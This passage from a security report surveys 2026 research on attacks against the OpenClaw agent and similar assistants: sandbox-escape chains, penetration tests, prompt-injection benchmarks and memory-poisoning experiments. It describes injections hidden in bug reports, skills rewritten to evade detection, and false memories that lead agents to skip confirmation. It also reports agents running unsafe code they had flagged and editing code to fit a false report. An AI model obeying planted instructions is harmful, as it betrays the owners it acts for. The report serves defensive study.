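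Some advisories state such limits more explicitly. A 26 September entry in stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw* describes a flaw in ClawHub, the skill registry, whose profile picture preview could be made to connect to an internal address. The maintainers had demonstrated the connection in a local test. The entry adds that nobody had demonstrated access to ClawHub's internal services, credential theft or code execution, all of which a reader would probably have assumed from the name of the flaw class alone.

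The January repair closed one route from the browser to the agent but left others open. On 26 February, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described a different chain of flaws that again let any website take control of a developer's agent.

### Claw Chain

Cyera, a data security company, disclosed four more flaws on 15 May in *Claw Chain* (2026). Two are in OpenShell, one of the sandboxes in which OpenClaw can run its tools. The scores in the table come from eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover*.

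| Flaw | Cause | What an attacker gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | The sandbox checks a file location, which can change before the program writes to it | Writing files outside the sandbox | 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | The command filter approves text that the shell then fills in with stored values | Passwords and access keys | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | A local process can present itself as the owner | Owner-level control of the agent | 7.8 |
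| CVE-2026-44113 | The sandbox checks a file location, which can change before the program reads from it | Reading files outside the sandbox | 7.7 |

The two OpenShell flaws are race conditions. The program checks that a location is permitted and uses it a moment later, so an attacker who is fast enough can swap the location in between. The usual fix is to make the check and the use a single step. The other two flaws repeat mistakes from the winter. One comes from judging a command by its text, and the other from accepting an unverified claim about identity.

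The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* describes how an attacker can combine the flaws. The attacker first gets code running inside the sandbox, for example through a prompt injection or a malicious plugin, and collects secrets. They then take over the agent's runtime with owner-level rights, and finally write files outside the sandbox to keep their access. The developers fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, about three weeks before Cyera's announcement.

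SecurityWeek's *‘Claw Chain’ OpenClaw Flaws Allow Sandbox Escape, Backdoor Delivery* notes that the attacker must execute code in the sandbox before the rest of the attack can proceed. Cyera's page cites large numbers of publicly reachable OpenClaw servers, but these include servers that never used OpenShell. If an agent has no sandbox, an injected command already runs on the owner's machine, so the attacker doesn't need an escape. The two file flaws therefore removed protection from owners who had set up a sandbox.

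Severity ratings for the flaws differ by source. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists two scores for each file flaw, 9.6 and 6.3 for the writing flaw and 7.7 and 6.3 for the reading flaw. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack* attributes the 9.6 to Cyera, and reports that GitHub's advisory data list the reading flaw as moderate, while Cyera rates it high. An organisation that immediately repairs only high and critical flaws would treat either flaw as urgent or routine depending on which score it used.

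### AISLE's automated search

AISLE, a company that sells AI-driven security analysis, ran its system over OpenClaw's code for about two weeks in early 2026. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company accounted for 15 of the first 73 advisories, of which one was critical, nine were high and five were moderate. The developers have fixed all 15 flaws.

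The critical flaw, with a score of 9.4, was in an add-on for phone calls. The add-on compared only the end of the caller's number with the allowlist and also accepted callers with no number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. Most of the other flaws were also failures to check who was contacting the agent. OpenClaw did not enforce the allowlist on the streaming service Twitch, and a webhook for another messaging service accepted any request that appeared to come from the same machine.

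Fort co-founded AISLE, and the post is partly an advertisement. It includes a ranking of finders that AISLE compiled and leads. The individual findings are easy to verify, because the credits appear on public advisories and the repairs are in the code. The comparison with other researchers is weaker. Fort writes that AISLE's findings "skew toward the top of the severity scale", but the proportion rated high or critical is almost the same for AISLE (ten of 15) as for the other credits in the ranking (39 of 60). Fort also gives no figure for false alarms, so maintainers cannot judge from the post how much sorting the system would save or create.

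The first 73 advisories look more like many people reporting separately in the same weeks than the coordinated audit that Suwansathit and colleagues describe. Besides AISLE, Fort's ranking names five contributors and lists 31 credits for everyone else. AISLE's 15 advisories are among the 73, which are among the 470, so adding these counts together would count some advisories more than once.

The two accounts also disagree on advisory numbers. Both describe the Nextcloud Talk flaw, but the university researchers give it a number that belongs to a Nostr adapter flaw in Fort's list. They also cite the gateway address flaw in the agent's tools under a number that appears to belong to CVE-2026-25253, while BeyondMachines lists the tool flaw separately as CVE-2026-26322, with a score of 7.6. The researchers' explanations quote the code directly and don't depend on the numbers. The developers' list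 is the better starting point for looking up a particular advisory.

Other companies have also used AI to search the same code for flaws. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, by the Chinese security company 360, reports more than 20 flaws across OpenClaw and products derived from it. The number of advisories has therefore grown partly because searching a large program for flaws became easier in the same months that OpenClaw became famous.

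### Penetration tests of two proprietary agents

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research carried out two penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system, on proprietary products that they do not name. Both products let a language model run code on a server, though neither was a persistent agent like OpenClaw. Their developers worked under stricter reviews than a volunteer project has.

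The coding assistant mentioned above read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. A developer started it by tagging a report. The testers acted as an outsider who could only file bug reports. They had the assistant's source code and a separate copy to attack, though they judge that a determined outsider could have succeeded without the code.

That was enough to mislead the assistant about the program it was meant to repair. When the error described in a report did not match the code, the assistant often relied on the report. It could even edit its own copy of the code to match the false description, then base its proposed repair on that copy. When an attack failed, the assistant's detailed explanations let the testers refine the next attempt.

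They then exploited the weak command filter to take control of the container running the assistant. The container still had access to cloud storage with copies of other customers' code, so one bug report could expose unrelated projects. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because it watched for suspicious outside connections, and these actions came from a trusted internal service.

The assistant's developers had relied on user consent, telling the testers that a user who tags a report agrees to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub displays formatted text, while the assistant read the raw text, where the testers had placed instructions that do not appear on the page. The user therefore could not see those instructions when giving consent.

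The other product let customers build their own chatbots and give them tools. It ran customers' code with few restrictions, on the assumption that customers would add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection back to them, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let the testers bypass the model. Inside the container, they found certificates and internal addresses, as well as files from earlier runs that could have belonged to other customers.

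The paper names no product, so it has no competitor to embarrass, which is an advantage over vendors' posts. But this also prevents outsiders from checking the findings. The team tests both IBM's own systems and those of others, and the paper does not identify the owner of either product, so readers cannot judge its independence. It reports that the owners received the details but not whether they fixed the flaws. Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are, but they do show that commercial review does not reliably prevent them.

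The same researchers read OpenClaw's code from February 2026 to see whether agents had improved. They found many more defences than in the two products, most of them allowlists. These lists can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, with complicated rules about which takes priority. An owner can easily write a valid policy that does not mean what they intended, and no automatic audit can detect this. OpenClaw's defences also included formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, for six components. The project had since withdrawn the files, so the researchers could not tell what anyone had proved.

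Their main worry is that an injected instruction could in theory make the agent switch off its own protections, because it runs with its owner's rights and can access its own program files. They see this risk, which no advisory could resolve, as a consequence of what the agent is for rather than a temporary bug such as CVE-2026-25253.

### The Trail of Bits review

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw in summer 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the developers' own announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws across 27 private advisories. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. In versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the developers fixed all the flaws they considered actionable. Version 2026.7.33 is for owners who stay on the long-term support line.

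Several of the causes are familiar from the spring. Permissions got lost when a request passed through several steps. Parts of the program used different names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name did not apply to another. The program sometimes checked one resource and then acted on a different one. The review also identified a problem specific to software that runs continuously. If an owner withdraws someone's access while the agent is in the middle of a long task, a program that checks permission only at the start will continue the task as if that person still had access.

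The review was part of a programme OpenAI launched on 22 June. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to search a project's code, then reproduce each finding by hand, remove duplicates, correct the severity and help write the fix. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* lists 13 of the 19 projects from the first week. OpenClaw is not among them, so it may have joined later.

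OpenAI had a stake in both the programme and OpenClaw. It ran the programme and supplied the models. It also employs OpenClaw's founder and supports the foundation with money and, as SecurityWeek reported, technical help. By November OpenAI was also describing how it runs persistent agents of this type itself. Participating projects receive subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's products, and their maintainers decide how to disclose what the engineers find.

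None of this suggests that anyone hid a flaw. A company that runs such agents has good reason to want the bugs found, and Trail of Bits has published other unfavorable results about the same project, including a way to bypass ClawHub's detector for malicious skills. The fixes are in public code, so a rival could look for anything the engineers missed.

The arrangement probably had more influence on what counted as a flaw. The engineers compare each finding with the project's own documentation and threat model before they report it. Trail of Bits says that without such guidance the models rate everything as critical, and that good documentation removes many false alarms. But OpenClaw's documentation treats a shared agent, unapproved shell commands and most prompt injection as expected behaviour. If the engineers followed it, the 24 flaws are the places where OpenClaw broke its own rules, and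 the review did little to assess whether those rules are good enough.

Trail of Bits found no critical flaws in this review, while the spring's 470 advisories included at least nine. The code may have become much safer, but this comparison does not establish that, because the advisories and the review did not cover the same code. Many of the earlier ratings also came from people who gained by a high score, while Trail of Bits corrected severity as part of its method. A better test would be a second review of the same version by a firm with no connection to OpenAI, using a threat model that OpenClaw's developers did not write.

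## Benchmark tests of agents under hostile input

Reading an agent's code can reveal a missing check, but not how often the model will follow instructions in a stranger's email. That depends on the model, the email's wording and, in part, chance. Researchers therefore run the same benchmark, a standard set of hostile cases, on several agents and count how many attacks work.

### What goes into a test case

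A test case usually starts with an ordinary job, such as copying figures from invoices into a form. The tester plants hostile text in one of the invoices or asks the agent for something unsafe. The agent works in a sealed environment with real or simulated tools, and a rule written in advance determines whether the attack succeeded.

Many studies use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks and a hand-written check for each of the attacker's goals. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings, which cover office email, Slack, travel booking and banking. *Conartist* (2026) applies a similar design to OpenClaw, with 80 user tasks and 576 attacks in an isolated installation.

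The scoring rule often checks the state of the system after the test. If the attacker wanted a file deleted, for example, the rule checks whether the file still exists. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rejects any case in which the file was missing from the start, because every agent would appear to have failed. It also rejects cases that place the hostile text where the agent has no reason to look.

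The benchmark's last filter keeps only attacks that worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benchmark is useful for comparing agents, but it overstates the risk because it excludes the attacks that failed. Even on the same agent and model, the attacks aimed at stored files succeeded only 81% to 91% of the time in the final test, so a single run of a case is a noisy measurement.

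The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack works. It means little without utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Six agents and 205 cases

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) compares OpenClaw with five commercial products built on it. Its 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of an intrusion, from exploring a network to stealing data and destroying files. Most of the cases it describes appear to give the agent an unsafe instruction directly, so the results mainly show what an agent refuses to do for someone who can already give it instructions.

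| Agent | Maker | Successful attacks | Rate | Rate without reconnaissance and discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent | 113 | 55% | 46% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 102 | 50% | 41% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 84 | 41% | 31% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 61 | 30% | 20% |
| OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 | OpenClaw's developers | 50 | 24% | 15% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw's developers | 40 | 20% | 9% |
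| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 33 | 16% | 7% |

The scoring is harsh. In the reconnaissance and discovery categories, an agent could fail by displaying the computer's network settings or listing its running services, which an owner might well ask for when the Wi-Fi stops working. The last column leaves out those 43 cases, and the rates drop sharply but the ranking stays the same.

Some of the remaining attack successes are also doubtful. In one "execution" case, AutoClaw only printed four test messages in a row. Others are hard to dismiss, such as QClaw disclosing credentials in 12 of 14 cases and sending data out in 12 of 15, and OpenClaw displaying a private key in full.

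Wang and colleagues conclude that the framework, meaning the program around the model, affects security as much as the model does. Their best evidence is a comparison of OpenClaw and KimiClaw, both running Kimi-K2.5. Attacks succeeded 50 times against OpenClaw and 84 times against KimiClaw, a gap too large to explain by chance. Changing the model inside OpenClaw made a difference of only ten cases. With about one run per case, that difference could easily be chance.

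The framework also changed which attacks worked. Attempts to move to other machines succeeded in one of 12 cases on OpenClaw and eight of 12 on KimiClaw, whereas data theft succeeded in three of 15 on OpenClaw and none on KimiClaw. KimiClaw's web page blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent, and the two products give the model different tools. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

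Li and colleagues found an even wider spread when they tested attacks on stored files. Across five OpenClaw-type agents, all running GPT-5.4, the attack success rate ranged from 9% to 65%. SeClaw, the safest, completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for OpenClaw, so it was safer partly because it got less done.

Wang and colleagues also sort the results by stage of processing, but this analysis contains mistakes. They credit QClaw with effective protection at the stage where tools run, based on 17 successful attacks out of 84, but their own category counts add up to 47. For AutoClaw, they leave the discovery cases out of the same stage, which lowers its attack success rate from 42% to 24%. The category counts are safer to rely on than the stage analysis.

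### VeriGrey and the rewritten skills

VeriGrey tests agents against attackers who try again when an attack fails. It adapts fuzzing, a standard way of finding bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs. VeriGrey records which tools the agent calls, uses that record to choose which hostile text to alter next, and has a language model rewrite the text so that the harmful step seems to be part of the user's task.

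For the OpenClaw case study, Zhang and colleagues found 74 skills in ClawHub's archive that security scanners had flagged. They chose ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the agent's records, and allowed up to 20 runs per skill with each of three models. OpenClaw followed the harmful instructions in one of the ten original skills with each model. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, it followed those in all ten with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

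The test counts a skill as a success if one run in 20 works, and the ten skills were not a random sample, so these figures are not the odds of a single attack succeeding. The test is still fairly realistic about what an attacker can do, because OpenClaw is free and anyone can install a copy and practice attacks on it before publishing a skill.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four defences on part of AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the model and up to 100 runs per user task.

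| Defence | Attacker's goals reached at least once | Ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Markers around outside text | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| A classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Allowing only the tools the task needs | 17.4% | 81.7% |

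The markers, which resemble those that OpenClaw puts around web pages and emails, hardly helped. Limiting the tools worked best and had little downside, which supports Willison's advice to remove a capability instead of trying to recognise every attack. However, the agent has to choose its tools before it reads any hostile text, and the tools needed for open-ended work may not be clear that early.

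In a separate test of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals. Gemini CLI restricted many of its file tools to the project folder but did not restrict its shell, so an injected instruction could reach the rest of the machine through the shell.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks in late 2026

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the strongest browser benchmark of the period. It started with more than a million pages that a deployed browser agent had read over the previous year, most of which automated filters had flagged as suspicious. Three language models voted on each page and found injections on about 58,000. Browser agents evidently encounter hostile text in normal use, but how often is still unknown because the pages were not a random sample.

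They then tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used the injection as it appeared on the original website. If that failed, an automated attacker used the agent's response to revise the text and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Attacker wanted a false answer | Attacker wanted an action |
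|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 did, but a persistent attacker was twice as likely to succeed against it. A ranking based only on fixed attacks would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 as safer. The last two columns split the 64-attempt results by the attacker's goal. The final column matters most for a persistent agent because it covers changes to files, messages and other stored data.

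Recognising an attack did not reliably protect a model. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page when the researchers asked it separately whether the page contained an injection. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that OpenClaw identified one skill as a likely attack but still went on to run the attacker's command.

Some of the BrowseSafe++ researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and the paper also promotes a detector they trained on the same collection. This gives them a reason to show that ordinary models need help. But the comparison between models doesn't involve the detector, and the researchers set the attacker's goals in advance.

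For agents that use the command line, Li and colleagues' benchmark includes 30 ordinary injection attacks alongside its 300 on stored files. Seven of the 30 ordinary attacks succeeded against OpenAI's Codex, and five succeeded against Claude Code. The Claude Code result looks much worse than the 720 failed attempts that Trajectory Labs reported, but Li and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and attacks that had already worked on another agent.

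### Injection scores in system cards

Model makers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's 2026 cards give injection results by setting and number of attempts, but the figures below come from other publications.

| Model and month | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
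| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, with an adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied (2026) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | A general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* |
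| Claude Opus 5, July | Browsing, in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The scores improved over the year. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% on the Gray Swan test and 2.09% on the adaptive coding test. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

The setting matters as much as the model. In February, the same model blocked every attack while coding, but repeated attacks usually succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. An always-on assistant with a browser and an inbox is closer to the second case. The number of attempts matters too. In the same test of the same model, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, while at least one attempt succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios when attacks were repeated. Percentages from two cards are comparable only if both count single attempts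 or both count scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.

Opus 5's perfect browsing score also reflects Anthropic's software. An owner who connects Opus 5 to OpenClaw gets the model's training but not necessarily the safeguards Anthropic builds around it.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. In an outside test, Chen and colleagues found it the most resistant of seven models, but their attacker still succeeded on nearly a third of tasks. These findings are compatible. Anthropic measured improvement over the earlier model, but an agent's owner also needs to know how much risk remains.

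### Small rates over many attempts

If each hostile input has a 0.5% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the inputs are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a success rate p and n inputs, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per input | 20 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
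| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The same arithmetic applies to a perfect score. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 129 single attempts without a failure about half the time. Zero failures in 129 scenarios therefore can't rule out a rate that would matter for an agent handling a busy inbox, unless the testers attacked each scenario many times.

Published success rates for repeated attacks are sometimes lower and sometimes higher than they would be if attempts were independent. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts against Opus 4.6 would be virtually certain to succeed, but the measured success rate was 78.6%. In some scenarios, the attack evidently failed however often the attacker tried. In the BrowseSafe++ results, independent attempts at the first-attempt success rate would have broken Sonnet 5 on 73% of tasks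 within 64 tries, but the attacker succeeded on 31%. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 27%, but the attacker reached 65% because the later attempts were better than the first.

Hostile inputs can also succeed for the same reason. If one owner in 200 has a setup that any hostile email can exploit, and everyone else is immune, the average success rate is still 0.5%, but receiving 200 hostile emails is no riskier for a given owner than receiving one. Real installations probably lie somewhere between this case and full independence. The 63% is better used as a warning that a small rate can add up than as a forecast for a particular owner. A forecast would also need the number of hostile inputs an owner receives, which none of these tests measure.

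### How test conditions differ from real use

In most of these tests, a simulated user makes one request and does nothing more. A real owner might notice something odd and stop the agent, or approve a step without reading it. With one of the original ClawHub skills, OpenClaw asked permission before every action and never ran the harmful command. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted it as resistant, although an owner in a hurry might have given permission.

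Settings also differ. Li and colleagues used each agent's official defaults, and Zhang and colleagues let Gemini CLI act without asking for approval. Owners who require approval for shell commands might be safer than these results suggest. Connecting a dozen accounts increases how much an owner could lose.

Models also change faster than the tests. The VeriGrey study used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues tested whether the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could detect injections, but did not run their adaptive attacks against either. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks is a reason not to assume so.

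Benchmarks also differ in how they define harm. Wang and colleagues list an attempted connection to another machine as a typical success for AutoClaw, whether or not the attacker would have gained anything from it. BrowseSafe++ used two scoring rules in separate experiments. In one, a language model judged that Sonnet 5 had followed an injection on at least 20% of pages. In the other, a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been met, and the unmodified injections had a 2% success rate. The experiments used different samples and setups, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, but a difference this large is a good reason to check how a benchmark defines success before interpreting its results.

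Long-term use is the hardest condition to reproduce. Li and colleagues ran short, separate tasks with simulated applications, and they list extended use over many sessions as future work. An agent that has been in use for three months has accumulated notes, summaries and scheduled jobs that a fresh test installation lacks.

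## Experiments on poisoned memory

Four experiments from 2026 tested agents' memory by planting a text in one session and checking what the agent did in later ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that these experiments build on. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store, while MINJA (2025) required only that the attacker could send the agent queries.

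### From reading to acting

Planted text must pass through several stages before it does harm. The agent must save it to memory and preserve its meaning when condensing or merging notes. A later session must then retrieve the text, and the model must act on it. The success rate for one stage can therefore be far higher than the rate for the whole attack.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail and to the payment service Stripe in test mode. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) paired realistic documents with 700 false memories that an attacker might want to plant. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with Hermes Agent on 3,240 cases. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one planted text through long series of ordinary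 tasks.

| Experiment | System tested | Models | Sessions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | One to plant, one to trigger | The same scenarios with clean memory |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Assistants with memory; OpenClaw for later actions | Six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One to plant, one later conversation | A simpler attack from earlier work |
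| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and Hermes | GPT-OSS-120B | One to plant, one follow-up | One agent against the other |
| Yang and colleagues | Five open-source memory systems | GPT-5.6 Luna, with three others in some tests | 3 to 60 | Plain text against automatically tuned text |

### What the agent writes down

Dash and colleagues describe four ways outside text gets into memory. The agent may obey a request to remember something, or follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. It may also save a summary of a long conversation, or turn a completed task into a reusable skill, which only Hermes did in this test. An attacker can exploit the last three without writing anything that looks like a command.

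OpenClaw stored the planted text in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. The gap was widest for invented facts presented as ordinary information, which OpenClaw saved 8% of the time and Hermes 65%. Dash and colleagues attribute this to Hermes's looser rules about what to save and its lower threshold for condensing its notes. The difference between the agents is more reliable than either percentage, because both ran on the same model and, for email, Slack and web tasks, the testers supplied the hostile text as a labelled block instead of letting the agent fetch it.

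The attack's success also depends on the model. With an automatically tuned text, Pulipaka and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to save a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs in 99.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. For memories meant to cause an action later, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The simpler attack almost never worked on either model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, so part of the weakness was in the software around the model.

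The researchers repeated some attacks by hand on public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 tries. Those attacks had already worked in the main experiment, so the 96% success rate does not apply to new attacks.

Two security companies have demonstrated attacks on OpenClaw itself. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, HiddenLayer, 2026) showed that a hostile web page could change the agent's standing instructions and stored memories. Walsh, of IronCore Labs, demonstrated another attack in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*. According to ClawBeat (2026), the agent recognised and refused the hostile text, but the text still ended up in its daily notes.

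### How summaries change a claim

In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, a user's claim from one session was sometimes stored in a note with more certainty than the user had expressed. An agent that sees only the note in a later session can't tell how tentative the original claim was. When the researchers edited such notes, the agents relied on them less.

Repetition has a similar effect. Dash and colleagues repeated a false statement, sometimes in different words, across material that OpenClaw and Hermes were reading. When the agents summarised the material, the statement got into OpenClaw's memory in 45% of cases and Hermes's in 85%, because the summarising model treated repetition as a sign of importance.

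Agents also copy planted instructions into new memory entries as they work. In all five memory systems, Yang and colleagues found the planted instruction in entries that the system wrote or rewrote after the session in which the instruction first appeared. If an agent follows a planted instruction and saves a record of the task, that record can carry the instruction into a later session. Tuned texts spread this way more than plain ones did.

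### Which notes come back

MemoryDojo shows that much can change between storing a text and using it. The table gives its results for plain text with GPT-5.6 Luna across 93 series of tasks, each within one area, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Later tasks in which it came back | Later tasks it affected | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
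| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Graphiti stored the planted text nearly every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It retrieves short facts about how people and things are related, and in one banking run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the planted text. Letta's failures were concentrated in a few series, where the text affected one task after another. With tuned text, the share of series affected rose to between 30% and 71%.

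In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a later request on a related topic brought back the false memory 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for an unrelated request. A false note about invoices would therefore usually have no effect until the owner asked about invoices.

The two agents that Dash and colleagues tested differed even more in how often they acted on planted entries than in how often they stored them. Hermes acted on 65% of the planted entries it had stored, and OpenClaw on 17%. Multiplying the storage and action rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

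The researchers say the results differ because Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for an entry. This explanation fits OpenClaw's older daily logs but not MEMORY.md, which loads automatically, so OpenClaw's low figure may depend on where the agent saved the text. The 5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk from a false entry in MEMORY.md.

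### How far the model trusts its notes

Wang, Tu and colleagues ran the same 12 harmful scenarios with clean and poisoned memory, five times each. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

| Model | Clean memory | False facts | Altered identity files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% |
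| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% |

In one scenario, the agent treated a batch of refunds as a significant decision and asked the owner to confirm it. After the researchers added a false record to its memory saying that such refunds were routine, the agent issued them without asking, even though the request and its tools were the same.

Half of the false-fact tests put the text in MEMORY.md, and the rest put it earlier in the same conversation. Once the text was in place, the models acted on it in 91% of the MEMORY.md tests and 70% of the conversation tests. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 80% and 40%. This is good evidence that models give a claim more authority when it appears in their own notes.

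In this experiment, the researchers planted the false facts by sending the agent chat messages as an owner would, which is an unusual advantage for an attacker. The experiment therefore measures the damage a poisoned memory can do, but gives little evidence of how likely a stranger is to plant one.

The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* reports that false memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, but this counts only cases in which the agent had already retrieved the false memory. Measured from the attempt to plant the memory through to the action, the rate for related tasks ranged from 3% to 66%, depending on the model. The 3% rate is probably for Sonnet 4.6, which acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved but rarely saved one.

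### Effects over many sessions

Planted text usually loses influence over time. In MemoryDojo's longer series, four of the five systems acted on it less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. The fifth, Letta, showed no decline and acted on it in about 15% of tasks.

Existing memories also weaken an attack. Yang and colleagues gave each system about 50 harmless conversations before planting the text. The text then affected 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. Letta, the most vulnerable system in some of the earlier tests, never acted on it. An agent with a long history may therefore be harder to poison than a new one.

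With Memora, the planted text still affected at least one later task in 45% of the series. The researchers planted only one text per series, whereas a real agent could encounter hostile text many times.

### Promotional links that target memory

Outside the laboratory, companies have tried to use memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking such a button opens an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt containing an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

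These counts measure attempts. They show that businesses consider assistants' memory worth targeting, but not how often an assistant saved the instruction or gave worse advice because of it. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless presents biased recommendations as something that had already happened. It also changes the 50 prompts to "over 50 companies".

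### Restoring a poisoned memory

OpenClaw's notes are plain text files, so an owner with a backup can easily restore a clean version. But Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw can also keep a search index in a separate database, which holds copies of the notes in short passages. Unless OpenClaw rebuilds the index after the owner restores the file, a search could still return the deleted text.

The same text may also be in a conversation summary, a scheduled job or a skill. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a rollback must cover everything the system derived from a bad entry, and that a report on a deletion should list any copies nobody could check. Lin and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which agents had built new skills from harmful ones. Removing only the original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills built from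 them as well recovered more, but not all.

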